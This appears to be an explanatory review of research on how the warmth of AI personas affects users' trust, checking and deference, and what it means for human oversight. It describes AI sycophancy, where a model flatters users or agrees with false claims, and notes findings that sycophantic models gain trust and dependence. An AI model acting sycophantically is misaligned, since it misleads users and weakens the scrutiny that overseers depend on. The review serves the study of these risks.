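# How the perceived warmth of AI personas affects human scrutiny and deference

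## What it means for an AI persona to seem warm

An AI persona is the consistent character and manner an AI system presents to its users. Developers shape it on purpose. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic wants its models to keep up a "warm relationship" with users, and services such as Replika build theirs for friendship and romance, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Perceived warmth is how far a person believes that someone or something is friendly and means them well. Researchers in psychology, computing and AI safety study whether this belief leads users to check a system's answers less, accept more of its mistakes, or hesitate to overrule it.

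In an experiment for *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century. Some participants had a chatbot that wrongly named the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads deadly disease but doesn't eat people. One version of the chatbot gave this answer in a flat tone. Another opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic together. If people accept the answer more often from the friendly chatbot, or check it less, then tone has influenced their judgement, because both versions make the same false claim.

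### Intent and ability

The usual vocabulary for such effects comes from the stereotype content model, which the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick developed to describe how people see individuals and groups. Its two dimensions are warmth, which is whether someone seems to mean well by us, and competence, which is whether they seem able to do what they set out to do. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006) puts friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy under competence.

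People judge warmth and competence separately, so an agent can seem warm and able, warm and inept, cold and able, or cold and inept. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, built all four kinds to play a small computer game. Two players walk around a room picking up coins in two colours. Any coin earns one point for whoever takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two points. The researchers trained one kind of agent to pursue only its own score and another to balance its score with its partner's. They made a clumsy version of each by overriding its moves half of the time. In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents. These participants rated the unselfish agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents that kept control of their moves as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred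 both unselfish agents to both selfish ones, and of the two selfish agents they preferred the clumsy one.

That preference for a clumsy opponent helps explain a further claim in this literature, that people judge warmth before competence. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) argues that a person meeting a stranger has to decide first whether the stranger is a friend or foe, and only then how able the stranger is to act on their intentions. Whether competence is welcome or alarming depends on that first judgment.

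Warmth also has two parts, and the difference is especially important for AI personas. Sociability is being friendly and pleasant to deal with, while moral character is being honest, fair and well disposed toward others. Con artists, for example, are usually very sociable but dishonest. A friendly tone is direct evidence only of sociability, since a chatbot can easily say "Amazing question!" regardless of whose interests it serves. The main concern is that people infer good character from sociability.

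### Whether people judge AI systems on these dimensions

The model describes how people see other people, so it could easily have failed for software. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) tested it on AI systems in nine studies with 3,300 participants, reported in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*. They first asked whether people treat AI systems as social actors. In a study of only 30 people, participants credited AI systems with intentions, goals and "a mind of its own" more than they did everyday tools with similar uses.

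McKee and colleagues next asked participants to describe AI systems in their own words, so that the questions would not suggest warmth or competence to them. Ninety-nine people wrote a few sentences each about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and the Netflix recommender, and software counted the words related to each dimension. About 9.4% of the content concerned warmth and 10.7% competence. Another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, with figures of 8.5% and 11.5%. Words about ability and morality were at least as common as words about any other trait measured. Both groups wrote more about competence than warmth, contrary to the warmth-first pattern. The researchers treat this as a hint that people may approach machines differently, and they call for more evidence. They measured how much people wrote about each dimension, which may not match which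 one people judged first or gave more weight.

When another 154 people rated the same systems on five-point scales, virtual assistants scored 3.11 for warmth and 3.68 for competence. Game-playing systems were rated about as competent (3.65) but colder (2.66). The best predictor of a system's warmth was how closely participants thought its interests matched their own, as the theory also predicts for humans.

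In the last study, 1,040 participants each played two rounds of a sharing game for money with a trained AI agent. Both players start a round with 10 tokens and choose how many to give away, and the other player receives five times the number given. A player who gives *c* tokens to a partner who gives *d* therefore ends the round with 10 − *c* + 5*d*. Before seeing any moves, participants who had read that the agent's rewards were closely aligned with theirs rated its warmth at 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.26 for those who had read that they were not. The effect of alignment was much larger after the two rounds of play. Participants gave more tokens to agents they had initially judged warm, but their initial judgements of competence had no detectable link to how much they gave.

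This is good evidence that people also judge AI by warmth and competence, though vacuum cleaners, chess programs and film recommenders do not talk the way a modern chatbot does. In *The silicon service spectrum*, Hernandez and Chekili (2024) later found that people see chatbots mainly along the same two dimensions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* that participants rated language models no less warm than other humans, and more competent. McKee's participants had rated most AI systems competent but cold, so public perception may have shifted once the systems began to converse. A survey by Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), *From tools to thieves*, also suggests a shift. They collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and the warmth of those metaphors rose by 41% over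 the period.

### What warmth is not

Several neighbouring notions tend to arrive together with warmth, and an experiment that varies one of them often varies others by accident.

Empathy can mean understanding what another person feels, or feeling it with them. A skilled interrogator understands a suspect's fear and uses it without any good will. Praise for a question about tigers is friendly but shows no grasp of anybody's feelings. Users of an AI system can see only whether its replies fit what they feel, and no warmth rating can settle whether the system shares the feeling. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior* usefully separates empathy from warmth by defining warmth as the employee's reaction and the system's empathic wording as something that triggers it.

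Politeness means keeping to the forms of respect. A bank's letter refusing a loan can be perfectly polite without seeming affectionate. McKee and colleagues found a similar gap between politeness and feeling in users. Participants said they were more likely to thank an AI system than a simple tool, but they expected to feel no more grateful to it.

Warmth is different from extraversion, which is outgoing, talkative energy. A quiet nurse may have very little extraversion, but most patients would call her warmer than a pushy salesman. The two traits are harder to tell apart in chatbots because language models are by default both friendly and extroverted, as Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) remark in *Personalized to Persuade*.

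Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It often accompanies warmth, but not always. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of companion robots for breathing, participants gave an animal-like robot an average warmth rating of 4.12 and two humanoid robots 4.00 and 3.91, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A machine-like robot scored lower, at 2.35. A robot can evidently seem warm without seeming human. AI can also seem human without seeming warm. In the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues gathered, some Americans described AI as a friend and others as a thief, both of which are human roles.

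Sycophancy is the easiest of these to confuse with warmth, and the confusion does the most damage. It is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues use the example of a user who writes that they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. A sycophantic reply offers sympathy and agrees. A reply could also disagree warmly, by saying that it is sorry the week has been so hard, explaining that the Earth is round, and offering to go through how we know. A reply can also flatter without warmth, for example by curtly telling the user that they are correct and reason better than most specialists. Ibrahim and colleagues call the desirable combination "warm but honest" disagreement and suggest skilled therapists as a model for it. Warmth and sycophancy are therefore separable in principle, but whether language models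 separate them in practice is an empirical question.

### How researchers add warmth and measure it

A warmth cue is any feature of wording, voice or behaviour that raises perceived warmth. The easiest way to add such cues is a written instruction to the model. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues told one chatbot that it was "a warm, friendly assistant" and that it used emojis and human-like language. They then had it rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers, so that the two versions would differ only in style. *Personalized to Persuade* used a stricter format, with one of three fixed greetings praising the question and emojis in set places. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models themselves by training them on replies with more empathy, informal wording and validating language.

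An AI can also seem warm through its behavior, without friendly words. The unselfish coin collectors never spoke, but they left their partner's coins alone, and people called them warm.

These methods manipulate somewhat different things. An agent that gives up points for its partner offers some evidence of good intent, whereas an emoji offers evidence of a friendly manner. Most chatbot experiments manipulate wording, so their results apply far more to sociability than to character. The fixed greeting "Amazing question!" is also praise, so participants who respond to it may be responding to friendliness, flattery or both, and the design cannot separate them.

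Measurement has the same unevenness. The most common tool is a short list of adjectives that participants rate for agreement:

| Study | Items in the warmth scale |
|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, both papers | warm, well-intentioned |
| *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do* | friendly, well-intentioned, warm, good-natured, sincere |
| Yazan and colleagues, both papers | warm, friendly, kind, enthusiastic |

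The robot study took its items from a six-item scale by Fiske and colleagues and dropped "trustworthy", so that the warmth score would not partly measure trust. The scale that Yazan and colleagues used has no item on intentions or sincerity, and one of its items, "enthusiastic", is closer to extraversion than to good will. A high score on this scale means that people found the answers friendly, but not necessarily that they thought the system meant well.

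Raters are slow and expensive, so some researchers score the text itself. Ibrahim and colleagues used a metric called SocioT, which uses the small language model GPT-2 to compare how probable a passage is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said" (along with similar pairs, such as mentor and examiner). Text that fits better after "friend" counts as warmer. Cheng and colleagues scored warmth and competence by placing each metaphor on scales of meaning derived from a language model. For anthropomorphism they used log [P(he or she) / P(it)], where P is the probability that a language model assigns to each pronoun in place of "AI". A score above zero means that the sentence treats AI as a person. These metrics can score thousands of replies, but they measure wording, so researchers still need human ratings to check that readers react as the scores predict. Ibrahim and colleagues collected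 some of these ratings.

Readers seem to pick up warmth from very little text. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had language models write short messages from imaginary users with assigned traits, then asked four annotators which message in a pair sounded warmer or more competent. The annotators' agreement with the assigned traits was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

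### Neutral assistants are not cold

In the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated even the neutral chatbots as somewhat warm, although these used no greetings or emojis. This affects how one should read almost every comparison between a warm chatbot and a neutral one. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants in *The Decision to Verify* gave the warm chatbot 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the ratings were 5.41 and 4.49. Explaining things in terms of the user's job or hobbies was enough to raise a neutral assistant's rating from 4.24 to 4.73.

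These experiments therefore compare a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one, a difference of about nine tenths of a point. A null result would mean that adding this much friendliness to an already friendly default had no detectable effect. It would not show how people respond to a cold assistant, because neither experiment included one.

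## What counts as trust, reliance, scrutiny and deference

A warmth rating measures how people feel about a chatbot, but people can like a chatbot and still ignore its advice. To find out whether warmth matters, researchers also have to measure trust, reliance, scrutiny and deference. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is following the system's answer. Scrutiny is the effort a person makes to check the answer before accepting it. Deference is accepting the system's judgement in place of one's own or another source's.

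Trust, reliance, scrutiny and deference often occur without one another. Imagine three nurses on a ward where software recommends drug doses. Anna trusts the software but recalculates every dose because the hospital requires it. Ben distrusts it but gives the dose it recommends, because the ward is short-staffed and the protocol requires him to. Carla scrutinises a dose by recalculating it and gets a different number, but she decides that she made a mistake and defers to the software by giving its dose.

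### Trust as an attitude

The definition of trust above comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated systems. It describes trust as an attitude that people form from their beliefs about a system. That attitude shapes their intention to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

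Lee and See describe failures caused by relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Other researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, notes that the field has no agreed definition, and his own includes a propensity to use the automation, which researchers may measure by actual use. If use counts as trust,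 then Ben trusts the dosing software, and no study could find that a warm persona raised trust without changing behaviour. Lee and See's definition allows for that result, so it suits the question better.

### Good will and ability as grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that lead people to trust someone. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is following principles the truster finds acceptable.

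Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well can help but may not want to. A mentor known for honesty may feel no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes to them. A kind mentor who doesn't understand office politics could damage the employee's career. Ability, honesty and kindness all matter for trust, and each can vary independently of the others.

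Perceived competence corresponds closely to ability, and perceived warmth mainly to benevolence. Warmth also overlaps somewhat with integrity, because it includes sincerity and morality. A friendly persona could therefore raise trust by making a system seem benevolent, even if people don't think it is more able.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on the task. Good will does not help an adviser know which animal killed the most people, so a friendly tone is a poor reason to believe a chatbot's answer to that question. Good will is more relevant when the adviser might have a motive to mislead, as when a shop's chatbot recommends a mattress. Even then, the motives that matter are largely those of the company behind the chatbot. Lee and See make a similar adjustment for machines by replacing benevolence with purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using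 it as intended.

Mayer and colleagues also propose that benevolence matters more as a relationship develops, because people need time to see how someone treats them. If the same is true of AI, single-session experiments could underestimate the effect of a caring persona.

### Measuring reliance and deference

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure cannot distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already had the same answer. For example, a chemist who agrees with a chatbot that the symbol for gold is Au has not relied on it.

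Agreement also mixes good reliance with bad. Researchers therefore split it by whether the AI was right:

overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a chatbot gives someone ten wrong answers and they accept six, their overreliance is 60%. A person who accepts everything has 100% overreliance and no underreliance, and a person who rejects everything has the reverse. Either error is therefore easy to eliminate alone, so a study that reports only one rate gives an incomplete measure of reliance.

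Even these rates can blame the AI for mistakes that people would have made without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. On the traditional way of counting, someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it is overreliant, although the advice changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 studies, people first answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise. This procedure allows two further measures:

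switch fraction = (answers changed to match the AI) / (answers that at first differed from the AI's)

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The switch fraction suits choices between options, and the weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If I guess that two cities are 200 km apart, the AI says 300 km, and I settle on 250 km, my weight of advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A value of 0 means I ignored the advice, and 1 means I adopted it completely. If the advice matches my first guess, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. Both measures track deference more closely than agreement does, because the person starts with a judgement they could give up.

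Neither measure shows whether the person was wise to give up their own answer. A finer method counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always defers scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

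It can also be reasonable to compare the AI's advice with the person's own answer rather than with the truth. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes people as over-reliant when they follow advice worse than the answer they would have reached themselves. Suppose a hiker expects a walk to take two hours, a chatbot says four, and the walk takes five. The chatbot was wrong, but the hiker was better off believing it. For questions with a single right answer, the two definitions agree unless the person would have been wrong anyway.

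The two-step procedure is somewhat artificial, because in ordinary life few people write down an answer before they ask a chatbot. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to the warm or the neutral version, so that both groups should know about equally much beforehand. If one group then accepts wrong answers more often, the persona is probably the cause, even if nobody recorded their first guesses.

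All of these measures work best for quiz questions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. Its influence can also build up over many turns. For writing tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft, and for personal advice, whether users reached their goal, perhaps weeks later. A study of trivia questions is weak evidence of whether people defer too much to a warm chatbot on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage.

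### Measuring scrutiny

The usual measure of scrutiny is the checking rate:

checking rate = (answers the person checked) / (answers the person received)

Researchers can measure scrutiny by asking people about it. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that they often double-check AI responses (an average of 3.41, where 3 is neutral). They neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10). These answers depend on memory, and people may want to seem careful. Yazan and colleagues instead used a browser extension to record the pages participants visited, which showed how many sources each person consulted and whether these were websites or other AI systems. They argue that earlier work, which asked participants only whether they had used outside sources, produced noisy results.

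Logs don't record the checking people do in their heads, as when a zoologist compares a chatbot's answer with what she already knows. A user who asks a second chatbot and gets the same mistake also appears careful in the log. Since the checking rate measures how often people look elsewhere, researchers also need to measure whether people catch the errors.

Catching errors is not enough to show good scrutiny, because a person can catch every error by doubting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test of people's skill at working with AI that places true but surprising statements next to planted errors. Candidates must correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

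### Accepting more is different from judging worse

If users accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one, they might have become more willing to accept any answer, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, separates these two changes.

On this account, each answer seems more or less plausible to the user. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some true statements sound odd and some false ones sound fine. The user accepts any answer whose plausibility is above a threshold. If they lower the threshold, they accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If right and wrong answers start to seem more alike, no threshold will separate them as well as before.

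Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to people who receive advice from AI. Let *H* be the rate at which a person accepts right advice and *F* the rate at which they accept wrong advice, which is the overreliance rate. Then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The first quantity, *d′*, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and zero means no ability at all. The second, *c*, is the person's general tendency, and a negative value means that they accept advice readily.

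The two quantities resemble two properties of trust that Lee and See distinguish, calibration and resolution. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in the system's capability. A persona could worsen calibration by making people trust everything a little more, or worsen resolution by making good and bad answers feel equally reassuring.

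Experimenters need a fair number of wrong answers to estimate either quantity. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* each saw three, so one person's overreliance could only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The z value is infinite at 0 and 1. A standard correction adds a half to the count and one to the total, which turns three acceptances out of three into 3.5/4, or 87.5%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this correction and estimating *d′* across several tasks.

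### When more agreement helps

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that users of a neutral chatbot accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A warm version raises these figures to 95% and 60%. Assume that users who reject a wrong answer go on to find the right one, and that users who reject a right answer end up wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the users' accuracy is

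*pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, users of the neutral version get 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82% of their answers right, and users of the warm version get 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%. Overreliance is ten percentage points higher with the warm version, but its users are more accurate overall because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. With an AI that is right only half the time, the warm version lowers accuracy from 70% to 67.5%. The two versions produce equal accuracy when 0.05*p* = 0.10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of the AI's answers that are right, which gives *p* = 2/3.

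The table adds a third group, who accept wrong answers exactly as often as users of the warm chatbot but have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Users | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% | 70% |
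| Warm chatbot, readier to accept | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 84% | 67.5% |
| Warm chatbot, worse at judging | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 76% | 62.5% |

An experimenter who measured only overreliance would find the same ten-point rise for both warm chatbots. But users who judge the AI's advice less well lose accuracy however good the AI is, while users who accept its advice more readily gain accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

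The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If users who reject a wrong answer find the right one only half the time, rejecting helps less, and the break-even point falls to 50%. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, it rises to about 91%, and the warm chatbot with 80% accuracy leaves users worse off. The example also assumes that both versions are equally accurate. If warmth cut the AI's own accuracy from 80% to about 76%, the users' two-point gain would disappear.

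It is therefore reasonable to accept some wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and gives a rule for setting the threshold. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one, and that accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad. A user should reject an answer only if its warning signs are at least four times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is eight times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose, that figure drops from four to one half, and much weaker signs are enough.

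People may start out too reluctant to accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, where the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. They would have done better to accept its advice more often. The AI mostly gave simple predictions rather than holding conversations, so people may respond differently to a chatbot's fluent paragraphs.

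### The argument in four premises

The worry that warm personas weaken human judgement combines several claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Warmth raises trust apart from competence. People who find a system warmer trust it more, even if they think it no more able. To test this, experimenters must hold perceived competence steady or measure it separately, since friendly wording might also make a system seem cleverer.

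2. That trust makes people accept more of the system's errors. The evidence has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because only then can one tell whether users have become readier to accept everything or worse at judging.

3. That trust also makes people check less. This could be false even if people do accept more errors, since they might consult just as many sources and give them less weight. It could also be true and do little harm, if people skip checks mainly on answers that are right.

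4. The same holds for overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this depends on detecting errors reliably, and they separate an overseer's ability to notice errors from their tendency to report them. A warm persona might affect either one. But overseers have a duty to look for mistakes, and the system may be directing its friendliness at somebody else, so results from ordinary users may not carry over to them.

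## Why warmth might lower scrutiny, and why it might raise it

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. The chatbot says it's glad he's looking after himself, then wrongly tells him the two are always safe together. He might accept this because he thinks the chatbot means well, because he likes it and isn't thinking hard, because its manner makes it seem knowledgeable, or because arguing with something so kind would feel rude. He might also suspect the compliment is a sales trick, or take the gushing as a sign of low intelligence, and ask a pharmacist instead. Psychologists and linguists have theories that explain most of these reactions, but the theories predict different things.

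### Good will and the check on honesty

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people could not safely rely on one another's word as heavily as they do unless they also monitored it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to walk into us but casually watch where they are going, and watch more closely when someone looks distracted or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust in general.

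This monitoring covers both what a person says and who says it. A reliable informant must be competent enough to have the right information and benevolent enough to want to share it. These traits are close to the ability and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues describe. Judging both for every speaker and topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings that people gave without a time limit.

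A warm greeting could therefore persuade people that an adviser means well before it answers, though it should not persuade them that the adviser is competent. If so, warmth should matter most when people have a reason to doubt the adviser's motives, so it should help the mattress shop's chatbot more than one that answers trivia questions.

### Liking as a shortcut

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker. Cues matter more when people care or know less about the topic. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a multiple-choice exam, where a prepared student thinks about each question and an unprepared one picks "b" because the last two answers were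 "c".

In Shelly Chaiken's similar theory, the rule that would apply to a likable speaker is "people generally agree with people they like." Chaiken (1980) tested it on 183 students in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. The students read an interview with a university administrator who called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. The others expected to discuss something else.

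Among students with little reason to think, the likable administrator shifted opinions by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.18, while the number of arguments had no detectable effect. Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and likability had no detectable effect on them (2.48 against 1.88). About ten days later, the 2.59-point shift had shrunk to 1.65, while opinions in the other group had barely changed.

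The pattern fits the theory, but Chaiken's data do not establish that the two groups differed. Likability had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but a direct test of whether its effect differed between them fell well short of significance (*p* = 0.25). Two earlier experiments, cited by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), offer some further support. In both, a speaker's credibility mattered more to people with less at stake, though credibility is not the same as likability.

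Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that there are two routes. On their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use whatever they can process with the effort they are willing to spend. On either account, warmth should most influence people who don't care much about the answer or can't judge it. Chatbot users often can't judge it, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. Petty and Cacioppo note that even a highly motivated person may have to rely on cues if they lack the knowledge to evaluate a message. The man with the tablets badly wants the right answer, but he may have little to judge it by except the manner of the reply.

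A shortcut should also affect which errors people make. People who skip the reasoning will tend to get worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which lowers *d′*, while those who have only stopped worrying about the adviser's honesty will tend to accept more of both, which lowers *c*.

### A halo around competence

A halo effect occurs when one good quality leads people to assume others. A warm chatbot would then seem more competent, and people would trust it for that reason. Something like this happened with the students in Chaiken's study, who rated the administrator who praised undergraduates as more expert than the one who insulted them, although an administrator's opinion of undergraduates has no bearing on what he knows about sleep.

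Perceived expertise was also the only rating of the administrator that clearly correlated with how far students changed their minds (0.29 in the less involved group and 0.25 in the more involved one). So he may have persuaded them by seeming knowledgeable, not because they followed a rule of agreeing with people they like. But coming to agree with him may also have led students to rate him as more expert.

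If the whole effect is a halo, meaning that people assume a warm chatbot is more competent, the first premise of the argument is false. Researchers need to rule this out because greetings alone can raise perceived competence. They could test for a halo by showing everyone the chatbot's past accuracy. People who know that it gets 80% of such questions right have less need to guess its ability from its manner, so the information should shrink a halo but not a reluctance to contradict the chatbot.

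### Politeness

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explain politeness through "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Telling someone that they are wrong threatens their face, so speakers soften the message, hint at it or keep quiet. Brown and Levinson express the seriousness of the threat as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. A higher total calls for more politeness.

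Politeness theory doesn't settle whether a warm persona makes disagreement harder. People may hesitate to correct a kind chatbot because it seems to have feelings to hurt. But friendliness also reduces social distance (*D*), and a smaller *D* means that less politeness is necessary. Many people contradict their friends more bluntly than they would a stranger.

Some evidence suggests that people are polite to computers. The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013) describes work by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon in which people hesitated to criticise a mediocre computer when they typed their evaluation on it, but were much franker when they used a different one. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to another computer. The users seem to have felt something like an obligation.

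Politeness affects what people say more than what they believe, so the man might thank the chatbot and then ignore it. If politeness causes the deference, people should defer more when they have to tell the chatbot it is wrong than when they answer privately. An experiment that has participants record their answers on a separate form could miss this effect, but the effect could still matter to an overseer who has to correct a system in conversation.

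### Friendliness as a sales tactic

People also know that friendliness can be a persuasion tactic. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, define persuasion knowledge as what people understand about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. A user who applies this knowledge to a chatbot notices its praise, wonders what the company wants, and discounts the praise or checks the answer.

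Warmth can raise suspicion even without good reason. In experiments with 102 people who bought sunglasses at a kiosk, clerks flattered some customers before the purchase, flattered others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest (Florida State University, 2007). Customers were suspicious of flattery even after they had paid, when the clerk had little left to gain.

HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, describes an experiment in which participants read a department store's leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. People who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people who had as long as they liked. Given time, people corrected for the flattery, but the researchers found that the favourable first reaction persisted and influenced attitudes more in the long run than the corrected one.

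Campbell and Kirmani (2000) offer a way to reconcile these results. They propose that people become suspicious of a salesperson when a selling motive comes easily to mind, or when they have enough spare attention to work it out. A shop clerk's motive is obvious, so even a busy customer thinks of it. A general-purpose chatbot's motive is less obvious, and its users are busy with their own tasks. On this account, warmth should raise scrutiny mainly when the chatbot is selling something or when someone reminds users whose interests it serves.

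The warnings in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave users that kind of reminder. The general version told participants that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade. A more specific version also named the side the model was told to argue for. According to the title, the intervention helped protect people, so they had probably not been applying all of this knowledge on their own.

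Recognising a persuasion tactic doesn't always make people suspicious. Grayson and Isaac argue that persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about when to trust an advertisement as well as when to doubt it (described in Kellogg Insight, 2017). A user might reason that a company careful about its chatbot's manners is also careful about the chatbot's answers.

People may also see through flattery and respond to it anyway. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer that gave some of them praise they knew was unrelated to their performance. They still thought better of the computer than people who received plain feedback did. In Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, an administrator who praised their university and city seemed warmer but less sincere than one who insulted both. When the topic had little relevance to them, students still moved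 further towards the flatterer's position (4.68 points) than towards the other administrator's (2.18). The flatterer gave one argument and the other gave five, so he may have seemed insincere because he offered so little support for his position. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants trusted a sycophantic model more and rated its responses as better. That model validated what users had done, which is a stronger inducement than a pleasant tone.

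### Warmth as a sign of low ability

The halo effect could also work in reverse, with warmth making a chatbot seem less competent. Americans, for example, tend to see elderly people as warm but not very competent. Users who think of chatbots this way might see one that uses emojis and exclamation marks as a toy. They would then check its answers more, or ignore them.

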